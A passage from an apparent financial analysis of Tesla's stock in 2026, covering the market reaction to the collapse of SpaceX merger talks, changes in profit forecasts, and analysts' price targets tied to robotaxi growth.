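If the chance drops to zero, the price falls by 1 − 1 ÷ 1.104, or 9.4%. With a beta of 2, the S&P 500's 1.02% fall on Monday accounts for about two points of Tesla's loss. The remaining 8.3% is close to 9.4%, though the 52% estimate was more than five weeks old. Investors also sold AI shares generally that day, and Nvidia lost 5.7%.

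Tesla's abnormal return of −8.3% on 7 December was well beyond the 4.7% needed for statistical significance. The reaction to the first rides without monitors, on 22 January, did not reach that threshold. Tesla's share price fell about $43 on 7 December, more than twice its $17.91 gain on 22 January.

Analysts disagreed about why the talks had failed. Dan Ives, formerly of Wedbush and now at Yorkville Ives, thought a deal would have had to value Tesla at more than $475 a share. William Blair's analysts thought the companies had concluded that regulators would block it, according to MarketWatch's *Tesla's stock slides as SpaceX merger talks are called off* (2026). They did not rule out new talks, so merger news could move the shares again.

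### Prices and targets in December

Tesla's share price of $368.12 was 18% below its close on 22 January and 15% below its price before Musk announced the first rides without monitors. The S&P 500 had risen 4.5% since 22 January. Uber was at $73.10 on 8 September, 11% below its January close. Lyft had dropped to $13.99 after its February results, 23% below its January close, and fell again on 8 September. An investor who had sold Uber and Lyft to buy Tesla on the Austin news would have made little or nothing, despite correctly predicting that the robotaxi fleet would grow.

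Lower profit forecasts could explain the fall in Tesla's share price. On 22 January the shares cost about 200 times expected profit, which was roughly $2.25 a share. By late November analysts expected Tesla to earn $1.72 a share in 2026, 23% less. At the December price, the shares cost about 214 times that forecast, a slightly higher ratio than in January. The comparison is uncertain because analysts measure profit in different ways, and Barchart's average forecast was already $1.68 in January.

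Analysts had become more favourable. Their average price target was 11% below the market price in January and 14% above it, at $419.05, in December.

| Firm | Advice | Price target | Compared with $368.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBC | Buy | $480 | +30% |
| Barclays | Buy | $450 | +22% |
| JPMorgan | Neutral | $430 | +17% |
| Morgan Stanley | Neutral | $410 | +11% |

JPMorgan changed its view the most. In April its analyst Ryan Brinkman valued the shares at $145. By October the bank had a neutral rating and a $415 target, according to dpa-AFX's *JPMORGAN stuft Tesla auf 'Neutral'* (2026). In December its target was $430, and the analyst Rajat Gupta wrote that robotaxis were spreading faster, dpa-AFX reported.

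RBC kept its price target for Tesla at $480 after the merger talks ended, according to dpa-AFX's *RBC stuft Tesla auf 'Outperform'* (2026). RBC analyst Tom Narayan saw a "silver lining" in the failure because it suggested that Tesla's board and shareholders thought the company was worth much more than its market price. This is weak evidence of what Tesla is worth, since a board that rejects an offer may be overestimating its company.

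Barclays raised its price target to $450, from $360 in January, when it upgraded the stock. It cited the expected merger, so it may not keep that target after the end of the talks.

Morgan Stanley raised its price target for Tesla from $400 to $410 after the third-quarter results and called this a turning point for the scale of the robotaxi business, according to 智通财经's *大摩看好特斯拉(TSLA.US)自动驾驶业务加速扩张 上调目标价至410美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. Robotaxis made up $120 a share of the bank's target in mid-October, according to 智通财经's *大摩：Robotaxi贡献特斯拉(TSLA.US)目标价120美元/股 Roadster凸显与SpaceX技术协同潜力* (2026). They had made up $125 in January, when Tesla had two or three cars running without monitors, but the bank's forecast then already included a larger fleet.
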